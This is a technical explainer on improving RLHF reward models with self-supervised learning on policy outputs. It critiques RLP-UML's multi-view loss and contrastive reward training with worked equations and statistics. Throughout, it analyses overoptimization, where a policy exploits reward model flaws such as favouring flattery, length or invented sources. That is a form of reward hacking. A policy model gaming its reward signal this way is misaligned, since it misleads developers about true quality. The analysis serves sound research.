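# Self-supervised learning on policy outputs to improve reward models

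## Why reward models misjudge the policy's own outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Most people find it far easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write down a rule for good answers, so developers collect these comparisons and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, and developers train the language model to earn high scores. The language model in training is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

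The reward model learns from comparisons of responses that the language model wrote before policy training began. Policy training changes how the language model writes, so the reward model eventually has to score kinds of text that nobody compared, and its scores become unreliable. Developers can ask annotators to compare the new responses, but this turns a single pass into repeated rounds of data gathering, reward learning and policy training, as Lang, Huang and Li (2024) point out in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*. Developers also have to maintain the quality of the labels throughout. Unlabelled responses drawn from the policy at its current stage of training, called *policy samples*, are easy to generate in any quantity. Several groups have tried to adapt the reward model to them through self-supervised learning, which is training on a target that the data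 itself supplies.

### From comparisons to a policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the training sequence that much later work follows. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model to imitate good answers to example prompts, producing the SFT model. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran this step on 10,000 instructions with LLaMA 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. AlpacaFarm is a testbed in which commercial language models can replace human annotators, and Lang and colleagues later built on its data and code.

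Next, the SFT model writes two responses to each prompt in a new set, and an annotator picks the better one. AlpacaFarm used another 10,000 instructions for this step. Crowd workers labelled them for about $3,000. A pool of 13 simulated annotators cost far less, and the developers flipped a quarter of the simulated labels at random to imitate human inconsistency.

The reward model then has to fit those choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that an annotator chooses response $y_c$ over response $y_r$, for prompt $x$, depend only on the difference between two scores:

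$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training minimises the average negative logarithm of that probability over the labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.693. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.127. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability or the loss, so scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

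The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model, changed only so that it outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard way to do this, which is to add a linear layer, called the *reward head*, on top of the final transformer layer.

Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, which starts as another copy of the SFT model. The common choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between drawing responses from the policy and adjusting the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective has two parts:

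$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term averages, over the policy's own responses, the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the policy than under the SFT model. A response that has become 100 times likelier contributes log 100, about 4.6, which lowers its reward by 0.09 points at $\beta = 0.02$, AlpacaFarm's setting for human comparisons. Wang and colleagues say the penalty preserves variety in the responses and keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate. It does the latter only by limiting how far the policy moves from the SFT model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that in their setting the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early,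 though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

### How far the responses drift

Dubois and colleagues measured drift in response length, which is the easiest kind to measure. The table gives the average response length in characters.

| System | Simulated comparisons | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 277.5 | 277.5 |
| Best-of-16 | 570.5 | 565.2 |
| Best-of-128 | 704.7 | 680.0 |
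| PPO, 20 steps | 637.7 | – |
| PPO, 40 steps | – | 683.1 |
| PPO, 80 steps | 863.4 | 623.7 |
| PPO, 200 steps | – | 495.6 |

The body of the same paper gives the PPO figure as "637 tokens", and Lang and colleagues repeat it as growth from 278 characters to 637 tokens. The correct unit must be characters, because the experiments capped every response at 300 tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word, several characters long on average, so the error would make 2.3-fold growth look closer to tenfold.

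*Best-of-n* means sampling n responses and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. It does not change the SFT model, so the doubling in length at n = 16 comes entirely from the reward model's choices. Human preferences partly justify these choices, since annotators preferred the longer response 62% of the time and the response with a list 69% of the time. With human comparisons, length also fell back between step 40 and step 200, so it did not increase steadily.

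A reward model can learn something true about one kind of response and still misjudge another. For example, people may like extra detail in answers of 200 to 400 characters but dislike padding beyond 800. A reward model that can give length only one weight, trained on the short answers, will fit them well and rank the long ones in the wrong order. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make the general argument in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Even with unlimited comparisons, training settles on the parameters that best fit pairs of responses from the SFT model. Once the policy has changed, the reward model needs the parameters that best fit pairs from the current policy, and the two sets typically match only at the first update. This argument assumes that no parameters let the reward model reproduce human judgement exactly, which is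 hard to doubt in practice.

One remedy, which needs no new labels, reweights each labelled pair by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the SFT model was. The error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so the guarantee is weakest when the policy has moved furthest from the SFT model and few of the labelled pairs resemble its current responses.

### Features, weights and two kinds of coverage

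Because the reward head is linear, the score splits into two factors:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot \varphi(x,y)$$

Here $\varphi(x,y)$ is the vector of internal activations from which the reward model computes its score, called the *features* or the representation, and $w$ is the head's weight vector. A comparison between two responses depends only on the difference between their features, $\delta = \varphi(x,y_c) - \varphi(x,y_r)$, because the gap in score is $w \cdot \delta$.

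*Feature coverage* is how well the features preserve differences among the policy's current responses. If an honest answer and a confidently invented one have the same feature vector, then $\delta = 0$ and every $w$ gives them the same score. Separating them requires changing the features, because retraining the head only changes $w$.

*Label coverage* is how far the labelled comparisons determine the head's weights along those differences. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to $w$ is $-(1-\sigma(w\cdot\delta))\,\delta$, so each labelled pair moves the weights only along its own $\delta$. Suppose a reward model has two features, correctness and flattery, and the labelled pairs differ only in correctness. Training sets the correctness weight, say to 2, and leaves the flattery weight at its initial value, say 0.5. A correct answer with no flattery, (1, 0), then scores 2, while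 a wrong answer with six units of flattery, (0, 6), scores 3. The features represent flattery, but the labels never trained its weight.

Unlabelled policy samples can help with feature coverage. If they show that responses now vary in flattery, a self-supervised loss can make the features represent that variation where they had blurred it. The samples can't be used to determine whether the weight on flattery should be positive, negative or zero, because nobody has judged flattery. They can still affect the reward indirectly, because changing $\varphi$ also changes where new responses lie relative to labelled ones. If the retrained features place a new kind of response next to an old kind, the existing weights will score the two similarly. That helps if people would have judged the two kinds alike and does harm if they would not, and the unlabelled samples don't show which is true.

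Theoretical work on preference data also finds that labels set a limit. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a result from Zhu and colleagues (2023) for rewards that are linear in known features. The ordinary fit to comparisons converges, but a policy trained on it can fail. A pessimistic fit, which lowers the scores of responses the data leave uncertain, succeeds under a coverage condition.

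Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much a policy can improve from M comparisons. They assume that every possible response has an independent, normally distributed *gold reward*, the standard of quality that the reward model should approximate. Under this assumption, the policy's average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed $\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ standard deviations with any method, where p is the share of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. With p = 1, the bound is 4.45 standard deviations for 10,000 comparisons and 4.94 for 100,000. It does not depend on the number of unlabelled responses. The independence assumption is severe, though, because it rules out inferring the quality of one response from that of a similar one, which is the purpose of having features.

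### Learning from text without labels

Self-supervised methods differ in the target they extract from the data. Many rely on *views*, which are two versions of an input that the loss treats as having the same content. The two views might be two crops of one photograph, or a sentence and its paraphrase.

A *contrastive loss* pulls the features of matched items together and pushes those of other items apart. For an item with features $z$, a match $z^{+}$ and a set of other items $z_j$, the general form is

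$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s(z,z^{+})/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(s(z,z^{+})/\tau\big) + \sum_j \exp\big(s(z,z_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where $s$ is a similarity, usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and $\tau$ is a temperature that sets how much small gaps in similarity count. Suppose the match has similarity 0.9, the only other item has 0.8, and the temperature is 0.05. Dividing gives 18 and 16, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-2})$, about 0.127. At a temperature of 1 the same similarities give 0.644, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. With a single other item the formula has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry loss, and 0.127 is also the loss for a chosen response that scores 2 points above its rival. The difference lies in who supplies the answer. A person decided which response was better, whereas a rule about matching decides which items belong together.

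Multi-view objectives train the features of one view to be informative about the other, so that the features capture the information the two views share. Some versions also penalise information that only one view contains. Lang and colleagues use an information bottleneck of this kind, with two policy responses to the same prompt as the views. The choice of views therefore determines which differences the features may lose. If one view is a long answer and the other a short one, the loss favours features that ignore length.

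Masked and next-token prediction use the text itself as the target. In masked prediction, the model predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides; in next-token prediction, it predicts each token from those before it. The loss for a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39. Training on policy samples this way pushes the features to retain whatever helps predict the policy's writing, including its topics, phrasing and layout habits. Much of this information has no bearing on quality, and the loss does not distinguish it from the information that does.

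### What accuracy leaves out

Most papers on reward models report *preference accuracy*, the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the reference judge. Wang and colleagues put agreement among annotators at about 0.6 to 0.7, so a reward model with 70% preference accuracy on human labels may already be close to the highest accuracy those labels allow.

*Win rate* evaluates the policy by the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to that of a fixed reference model. On AlpacaFarm's 805 test instructions, with human judges and OpenAI's Davinci003 as the reference, PPO raised the win rate from 44.3% to 55.1%. ChatGPT, instructed to stay under 1,000 characters, reached only 52.9%. On a related test with slightly different simulated judges, ChatGPT had a win rate of 89% without the limit, and the PPO model had 44%. If a judge prefers long answers,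 writing longer answers raises the win rate, and the reward model may have learned the same preference from its labels.

Gao and colleagues measured gold reward without paying for many human labels by replacing the annotators with a large fixed reward model and training smaller reward models on its labels. With this setup they charted *overoptimization*, the stage of training at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Dubois and colleagues saw the same pattern with human comparisons. *Exploitability* is how much gold reward is lost when a policy is optimised hard against the reward model. Gao and colleagues treated the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score as a sign of exploitability.

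A reward model with high preference accuracy can still be exploitable, because accuracy averages over pairs while optimisation searches for the highest-scoring responses. Suppose a reward model orders every ordinary pair correctly, but one response in a thousand has a flaw that earns it the top score although it is the worst answer available. A random pair contains such a response about 0.2% of the time, so accuracy is 99.8%. Best-of-16 returns a flawed answer on 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1000 does so on 63%. PPO can do worse than sampling, since it makes flawed responses more common as it trains. Accuracy also measures only the order of two scores, while the policy's reward depends on their size.

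Measured accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test set. In the toy example, the reward model would score perfectly on SFT pairs that differ only in correctness, and its weight on flattery would go untested. Held-out performance is still somewhat informative. Gao and colleagues conjectured that two reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found what they call weak evidence for it. But their held-out pairs came from the same pool as the training pairs, so the policy that produced them had not yet been optimised against the reward model under test.

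## Two responses to one prompt as two views of the same content

Lang and colleagues at Alibaba train the reward model's features on the policy's unlabelled responses, treating two responses to the same prompt as two views of the same content. They call the framework Reward Learning on Policy (RLP) and this version RLP-UML, for unsupervised multi-view learning. It slightly outperformed ordinary PPO on every test in the paper, but the gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. The loss also assumes that two responses to one prompt are equivalent in everything that matters, whereas a reward model has to tell them apart.

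### How RLP retrains the reward model

RLP has five steps. The first three are the usual ones: collecting comparisons, training a reward model and training a policy with PPO. In step 4, developers sample responses from that policy and retrain the reward model on the original comparisons and the unlabelled samples. In step 5, they train a new policy against the retrained reward model, again starting from the SFT model.

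Lang and colleagues ran this on LLaMA 7B with AlpacaFarm's 10,000 labelled pairs and default settings. Step 4 samples ten policy responses to each of 20,000 unlabelled instructions, or 200,000 in total.

RLP uses the policy from step 3 only to generate samples. The final policy starts again from the SFT model, so its text resembles the labelled pairs early in training and probably becomes more like the samples later. The retrained reward model was trained on both. However, the final policy optimises a different reward from the step-3 policy, so its text may drift away from both, and RLP does not sample from it to retrain the reward model again.

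RLP-SPG, the other variant, drops the self-supervised loss and builds synthetic comparisons from the same ten responses. Its win rates were 50.2% on AlpacaFarm, 50.5% on LLMBar, 62.5% on Vicuna and 57.4% with human judges.

### The multi-view loss

For each prompt $x$, RLP-UML takes two of the ten responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and forms the views $v_1 = (x, y_1)$ and $v_2 = (x, y_2)$. The reward model reads each view. Two small networks of three layers each then turn the output of its final transformer layer into a Gaussian distribution, one network supplying the mean and the other the spread. The coordinates of the Gaussian are independent of one another. An *encoding* $z$ is a draw from this distribution, and the loss on a pair of encodings is

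$$\mathcal{L}_{M} = -\,I(z_1; z_2) + D_{\mathrm{SKL}}\big(p(z \mid v_1)\,\|\,p(z \mid v_2)\big)$$

Step 4 minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{M}$, where the Bradley–Terry loss covers the labelled pairs and the multi-view loss covers the policy samples.

The first term contains the *mutual information* $I(z_1;z_2)$, which measures how much knowing one encoding reduces uncertainty about the other and is zero if the two are independent. Lang and colleagues estimate it with the Jensen–Shannon estimator, which trains an extra network to tell whether two encodings come from responses to the same prompt or to different prompts. The estimate rises as the encodings make this task easier, so the term favours encodings that reveal when two responses answer the same prompt.

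The second term is a symmetrised KL divergence, the average of the divergence from the first Gaussian to the second and the divergence from the second to the first. For a single coordinate, the divergence between two Gaussians is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1} + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + (\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma_2^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose one coordinate tracks correctness, with mean 1 for a correct response, mean −1 for an incorrect one, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The divergence is $2^2/2 = 2$ in each direction, so the symmetrised value is also 2, and with a weight of 0.5 it adds 1.0 to the total loss. Training can reduce this term by moving the means together, which removes the distinction, or by increasing the standard deviations, which blurs it. With both standard deviations at 2, the divergence falls to 0.5. The formula is the same for a coordinate that tracks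 whether the response opens with "Sure" or "Certainly".

The loss comes from work on images. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, started from the information bottleneck, a principle that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000. It favours features that keep what is useful for predicting a target and discard the rest, because anything else in the features is a chance to learn accidental patterns. With labels, training can measure directly what is useful. Federici and colleagues wanted to do without labels, and they used a second view to decide what to discard. For an encoding $z_1$ of the first view, they split its information in two:

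$$I(v_1;z_1) = I(v_1;z_1 \mid v_2) + I(v_2;z_1)$$

The last term measures the information the encoding contains about the other view. The term before it measures the information the encoding contains that is found only in its own view. The loss trains the encoder to keep the shared information and discard the rest. For example, if the two views are photographs of a cup from different angles, the encoding should represent the cup but not the angle.

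Federici and colleagues prove that this is safe under a condition they call *mutual redundancy*. For a target $q$, it requires

$$I(q; v_1 \mid v_2) = I(q; v_2 \mid v_1) = 0$$

If either view alone gives as much information about the target as both together, features that keep everything the views share also keep all of that information.

### Results on LLaMA 7B

The table gives win rates against Davinci003. The last column is the standard error of the difference between two win rates, calculated from the number of prompts assuming the two sets of judgements are independent.

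| Test set | Judges | Prompts | PPO | RLP-UML | Gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | simulated | 805 | 46.8% | 49.1% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| AlpacaFarm | human | 805 | 55.1% | 56.5% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| LLMBar | simulated | 100 | 47.5% | 48.5% | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| Vicuna | simulated | 80 | 57.5% | 61.3% | 3.8 | 7.8 |

No gain exceeds one standard error. The gain is three prompts out of 80 on Vicuna and one out of 100 on LLMBar. All four gains are positive, which is some evidence of improvement, but AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions include the Vicuna evaluation set, so Vicuna adds little independent evidence. Combining the other three gains with equal weight, as if they were independent, gives a gain of 0.94 standard errors.

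A paired analysis might be more favourable, because both systems answered the same prompts and some prompts are easier than others against the same reference answer. If the judgements for the two systems had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error on AlpacaFarm would fall to about 1.8 points, and the 2.3-point gain would be 1.3 standard errors. Calculating the actual figure would require the individual judgements, and the paper reports only averages. With unpaired judgements, it would take about 3,800 prompts for a 2.3-point gain to reach two standard errors. However, the standard error covers only the choice of prompts, so it understates the uncertainty. Two PPO runs that differ only in their random seed produce different policies, and the paper gives only one number per method.

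Lang and colleagues also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. RLP-UML scored 37.6, PPO 36.9 and the base LLaMA model 35.2. The exam tests the policy's knowledge, so even a clear difference would be weak evidence about the reward model.

To find out which part of the loss mattered, they replaced it with three alternatives in step 4. InfoMax maximises the information that an encoding holds about its own input and doesn't use a second view. The multi-view information loss keeps the $-I(z_1;z_2)$ term and drops the KL term. The contrastive loss follows SwAV, a method for learning image features, and treats responses to the same prompt as matched items.

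| Self-supervised loss in step 4 | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining (PPO) | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| InfoMax | 44.4% | 46.5% |
| Multi-view information | 48.1% | 47.5% |
| Contrastive | 48.2% | 46.5% |
| RLP-UML | 49.1% | 48.5% |

Lang and colleagues conclude that the full loss "effectively removes the superficial information". That conclusion depends on a one-point gap between RLP-UML and multi-view information on each test, which is about 0.4 standard errors on AlpacaFarm and 0.1 on LLMBar. Win rates are also only indirect evidence of what the features contain, and the paper doesn't measure the features themselves. The clearest result in the table is that InfoMax scored 4.7 points below RLP-UML, or 1.9 standard errors, and also below plain PPO. So retraining the reward model on policy samples doesn't always help, and the choice of loss may matter more than the use of the samples.

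### Measurements missing from the paper

Step 4 is meant to make the reward model more accurate on the policy's responses, so the obvious measurement is its preference accuracy on pairs of those responses before and after retraining. Lang and colleagues report the "before" figure, but as part of a test of ways to produce synthetic comparisons. The original reward model chose between two responses to each instruction, and its choices agreed with those of AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator 56% of the time. The other methods of producing synthetic labels scored between 52% and 59%.

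An accuracy of 56% is low, which fits the paper's premise that the reward model struggles on the policy's text, but part of the shortfall may come from the judge. AlpacaFarm randomly flips a quarter of its training annotators' labels, and the paper doesn't say whether the annotator here was one of these. If it was, even a perfect reward model would score 75%, and an observed 56% would correspond to 62% agreement with the unflipped labels. The paper gives no matching figure for the RLP-UML reward model, though simulated labels are cheap and 1,000 pairs are enough to measure accuracy with a standard error of 1.6 points.

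The paper also has no overoptimization curve like those Gao and colleagues drew. A win rate at the end of training gives only one point on that curve. That might not be enough to detect whether RLP-UML postponed the fall in gold reward without raising its peak, and it isn't enough to tell whether the final policy had already passed its peak.

A third gap is the lack of a control that retrains the reward model without policy samples. Unlike the PPO baseline, RLP-UML trains a second reward model with an extra loss, and then a second policy. The second round of training could change the win rate on its own. A good control would run steps 4 and 5 with the multi-view loss applied to SFT responses, or with no multi-view loss.

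Lang and colleagues took their baseline AlpacaFarm results for PPO, SFT and best-of-n from Dubois and colleagues' paper. They trained their own policies with the same code but in separate runs, and commercial models used as judges can change between evaluations. A small systematic difference between the two sets of experiments would look like a gain for every RLP method.

Some of the other results fit that explanation. When Lang and colleagues retrained the reward model on comparisons it had labelled itself, the new policy reached 48.9%, compared with 49.1% for RLP-UML. Those labels contain no outside judgement. The multi-view information and contrastive versions reached 48.1% and 48.2%. So several different ways of using the policy samples scored one to two points above the quoted baseline. They might all benefit from exposure to the policy's text, or they might share an advantage unrelated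 to it. But InfoMax scored 44.4%, and a version that used labels from the policy itself scored 46.0%, which is evidence against a uniform advantage.

The paper also doesn't report response length or format. Its example is a question about which drawers to have for clothes. The SFT and PPO answers are single paragraphs, while the RLP-UML answer is a bulleted list that includes a drawer for "sweaters, sweaters, and jackets". Lang and colleagues describe the RLP answers as more comprehensive. AlpacaFarm's annotators tended to prefer lists, so a reward model that favored lists more strongly would also produce a higher win rate. One example can't establish that this happened. Reporting the average length and the share of answers with lists for both PPO and RLP-UML would do much to settle the question.

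### Do two responses share everything relevant?

Lang and colleagues describe two responses to one prompt as views that "preserve the same task-relevant information". They cite a survey of multi-view learning for this claim but don't test it. The best-of-n results they quote count against it, because choosing among responses can only help if some are better than others. On AlpacaFarm, best-of-n raised the SFT model's win rate from 36.7% to 45.0% with simulated judges, a gain of 3.4 standard errors, and from 44.3% to 50.7% with human judges. PPO may reduce the variety among responses, but in the synthetic-label experiments the judge's choices between policy responses are still partly predictable, which they wouldn't be if the responses were equally good. RLP-SPG also depends on some of the ten responses being better than the rest.

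In their image experiments, Federici and colleagues chose pairs of views to satisfy the condition. For Sketchy, a dataset of photographs and hand-drawn sketches, they paired a photograph with a sketch from the same class, using the class labels to ensure that both views agreed on the target. For handwritten digits, they made both views from one image, with shifts and pixel noise small enough to leave the digit recognisable. The equivalent for a reward model would be to pair two responses of equal quality, but this requires the quality judgements that the method is meant to do without.

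They also worked out what happens if the condition fails. For any encoding $z_1$ of the first view,

$$I(q;z_1) \ge I(q;v_1,v_2) - I(v_1;v_2 \mid z_1) - I(q;v_1 \mid v_2) - I(q;v_2 \mid v_1)$$

The last two terms measure how far the views are from being redundant, and they limit how much information about the target can be lost. Suppose the target is the quality of the first response, and each response to a given prompt is good or bad with equal probability, independently of the other. Together the views hold one bit about the target. The second response carries no information about the first one's quality, so $I(q;v_1 \mid v_2)$ is also one bit. Even if the other two terms are zero, the guarantee is $1 - 0 - 1 - 0 = 0$, so the encoding can lose all information about quality without violating the theorem.

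The loss actually favours that outcome. Both views contain the prompt, and the policy samples the two responses independently, so one response gives no information about the other beyond what the prompt already gives. The information that the views share is therefore

$$I(v_1;v_2) = H(x) + I(y_1;y_2 \mid x) = H(x)$$

where $H(x)$ is the uncertainty about which prompt it is. For 20,000 equally likely prompts this is $\log 20{,}000$, about 9.9. The two views have the prompt in common and nothing else. An encoding that records the prompt and ignores the response can come as close as one likes to the maximum of the mutual information term, and it brings the KL term to zero. No other kind of encoding can achieve a lower value of the RLP-UML loss.

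An encoding that gives two responses to a prompt the same vector is useless for comparing them, because they also get the same score. Adding prompt information to richer features doesn't directly help a linear reward head either, because it adds the same amount to the score of every response to that prompt and cancels out of each comparison. It can help only indirectly, if earlier layers use it to determine what a good response would be.

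Real training stops well short of this optimum, and Federici and colleagues found that the multi-view loss can still work when its condition holds only approximately. In one of their tests, the two views were a Flickr photograph and the tags users had attached to it. Tags leave out much of what is in a picture, so the views aren't fully redundant. Their loss multiplies the KL term by a coefficient $\beta$. Setting $\beta = 1$ helped a great deal when labels were scarce but slightly reduced accuracy when all the labels were available, and they suggest that the lack of redundancy caused the reduction. The best value on validation data was 0.001. RLP-UML has no such coefficient, which is equivalent to $\beta = 1$. Its weight of 0.5 scales the mutual information and the KL term together, so it doesn't change the balance between them, and the paper includes no experiment with a weaker KL term.

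### The case for the method

The reward model can score responses without using the encodings. Lang and colleagues describe the standard reward head, which reads the final transformer layer, and the networks that produce the Gaussians read the same layer. They do not suggest that step 4 makes the head read the encodings instead.

This arrangement is the best argument for the method, because the encoding networks can extract only what two responses share while the final layer keeps the differences in quality for the reward head. Suppose the final layer represents both topic and correctness. If the encoding networks encode only the topic, the KL term is zero, and the loss does not push the final layer to discard correctness. The Bradley–Terry loss trains the final layer to keep any difference that predicts the labels.

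If the head took the encodings as input instead, the two losses would conflict directly. In the earlier example, separating a correct response from an incorrect one by two units added 1.0 to the multi-view term. With a head weight of 1, the same separation on a labelled pair reduces the Bradley–Terry loss by only 0.566, from 0.693 to 0.127. Training would therefore shrink the separation, although the head could restore some of the score difference by increasing its weight.

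But this defence also weakens the explanation for why the method should work. If only the encoding networks discard superficial information, the final layer keeps it and the reward head can still use it. The transformer does still train on the policy's text, because the gradient of the multi-view loss flows back through the encoding networks, and so it learns to represent the text's topics consistently. That might help the reward model interpret unfamiliar responses, but it gives no particular reason to expect better judgements of quality.

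A more ambitious case for the method assumes that compression does reach the features the reward head uses. Training on the labels preserves the differences they cover, while the multi-view loss shrinks other differences between responses to the same prompt. In the earlier toy example, the labels had not constrained the weight on flattery, and a correct answer scored 2 while a wrong answer with six units of flattery scored 3. Flattery varies between responses to the same prompt, so the multi-view loss would shrink that feature. If it halved the feature, the wrong answer would score 1.5, below the correct answer's 2. Correctness also varies between responses, but training on the labels counteracts its removal.

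On this account, RLP-UML would make a reward model harder to exploit by reducing its feature coverage, since it would remove differences among the policy's responses. Where the original labels don't cover a difference, the loss would suppress it whether it was useful or harmful. For example, if the policy began to invent sources and SFT responses rarely did, the loss would push the features of invented and real sources closer together. That would make it harder to teach the reward model the distinction with labels collected later.

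Separate encoding networks protect quality by keeping the compression away from the reward head, but the compression has to reach the reward head to make it resistant to exploitation. The paper doesn't show how much compression should reach it to balance the two. One could investigate this by measuring how far apart the final-layer features of the ten responses to each prompt are before and after step 4. If the spread shrank in directions that the labelled pairs don't cover and stayed the same in directions they do, that would support the more ambitious account.

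### Later work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of RLP-UML or a direct criticism of its choice of views. Lang and colleagues tested only LLaMA 7B, only in English, and left larger models to later work. Other researchers still use the information bottleneck in reward models but have changed how training decides what to discard. *InfoRM* (2024) learns the bottleneck from human preferences, so the labels determine which information is relevant and the model needs no second view. This avoids the redundancy assumption, but the method then depends on what the labelled comparisons cover. The InfoRM experiments used reward models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and the paper adds a method for detecting overoptimization during training.

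*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* also draws on the information bottleneck and focuses on known biases in preference data, such as the tendency of longer responses to be preferred. RLP-UML can discourage reliance on length only when the two responses in a view pair differ in length.

Another way to keep the multi-view loss is to build both views from a single response. Federici and colleagues prove that two altered copies of one input are mutually redundant if neither alteration loses any information about the target. *DRIBO* (2021) used this approach in reinforcement learning, making two views of an agent's observation with random augmentations. This is harder with text than with images, where a shift of a few pixels leaves the object unchanged. Deleting one word from an answer can reverse its meaning, and a paraphrase can be clearer or vaguer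 than the original. A reward model would need alterations that people consistently judge not to affect quality, and checking that would take some human labels, though probably far fewer than a new round of comparisons.

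## Pushing responses apart in features and in scores

Taking both views from one response is safer than taking them from two. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, a 2024 report from Fudan University, describes a way to do this without altering the text. The Fudan team used it for the opposite purpose to RLP-UML, keeping responses apart in the reward model's features so that the reward head can score them differently. The report also introduced MetaRM, which pushes apart the scores themselves and, unlike the feature method, uses policy samples. MetaRM clearly beat ordinary PPO, but nobody has measured whether its wider score gaps are more often correct. In a 2026 experiment that widened score gaps directly, average accuracy barely changed.

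### Contrastive losses on labelled pairs

The Fudan team wanted the reward model to distinguish better between chosen and rejected responses. They added a contrastive loss to ordinary reward training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added loss. They tried two versions, SimCSE and SwAV.

SimCSE, a 2021 method for training sentence representations, runs each sentence through the network twice with dropout. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's activations during training, so the two passes give slightly different features. The Fudan team set the share at 0.05, so about one activation in ten is dropped in one pass but kept in the other (2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095). Training pulls the two versions of a response's features together and pushes them away from those of the other responses in the batch.

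Both views contain the whole response, so they necessarily reflect the same quality. An encoding that ignores the response can satisfy the RLP-UML loss, but it fails here because it can't distinguish a response from the other answer to the same prompt.

The contrastive loss mostly separates answers to the same prompt. Suppose two passes over one answer have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and that answer has a similarity of 0.95 to the other answer to the same prompt and 0.30 to an answer to an unrelated prompt. At a temperature of 0.05, the loss is about 0.37. The softmax gives 31% of the probability to the other answer to the same prompt and less than a millionth to the unrelated answer. The gradient for each of these two similarities is its probability divided by the temperature, so the loss pushes the two competing answers apart strongly and has almost no effect on the unrelated one. The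 gradient on the competing answers' similarity is 0.31/0.05, or about 6, whereas the Bradley–Terry gradient on a score gap never exceeds 1, so a large $\lambda$ could let the contrastive loss dominate training.

SimCSE pushes the features of two answers apart whether or not one is better, so two correct answers in different words are separated just as a correct and an incorrect answer are. This makes the responses in the batch cover more of the feature space, but only the Bradley–Terry loss determines which differences lead to higher reward.

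The Fudan team also had to choose whether to contrast the features of individual responses, as above, or the preference difference $\delta$ between the chosen and rejected responses. Anything the prompt contributes equally to both responses cancels out of $\delta$, so the model can't minimise the contrastive loss just by recognising the topic.

A contrastive loss on the differences $\delta$ pushes those from separate pairs to point in separate directions, while the reward head needs every $\delta$ to have a positive component along its weight vector $w$. Both can hold at once, but the head then needs larger weights. If 100 differences of length 1 all point the same way, a weight vector of length 1 gives each a score gap of 1. If they are all perpendicular to one another, the largest equal gap it can give them is 0.1, so the weight vector must be ten times as long to produce the same gaps.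 The benefit is that the features keep separate the different reasons for preferring an answer, such as accuracy in one pair and clarity in another.

SwAV compares responses through a set of *prototypes*, trainable vectors that act as cluster centres, rather than directly with each other. For each view, it computes a soft assignment to the prototypes and trains the features of one view to predict the assignment of the other. A constraint spreads each batch evenly over the prototypes, because otherwise training could put every response in one cluster.

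SwAV is probably the weaker method for separating responses in a reward model. Its loss doesn't push apart two responses in the same cluster, and answers to the same prompt tend to share a cluster because they are on the same topic. If there are fewer prototypes than prompts, clustering by topic satisfies the loss without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. The choice of views matters as much as the choice of loss. Lang and colleagues also tried SwAV, but they matched different responses to the same prompt, which pulls together responses that the Fudan version allows to separate.

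Both Fudan versions run on the labelled preference pairs. SimCSE on individual responses needs no labels, so the team could have applied it to policy samples, but in their experiments they trained the features only on text that annotators had already compared. Any benefit on the policy's later outputs has to come from generalisation. In the earlier example of correctness and flattery, if flattery hardly varies among the labelled responses, neither contrastive loss pushes the features to represent it.

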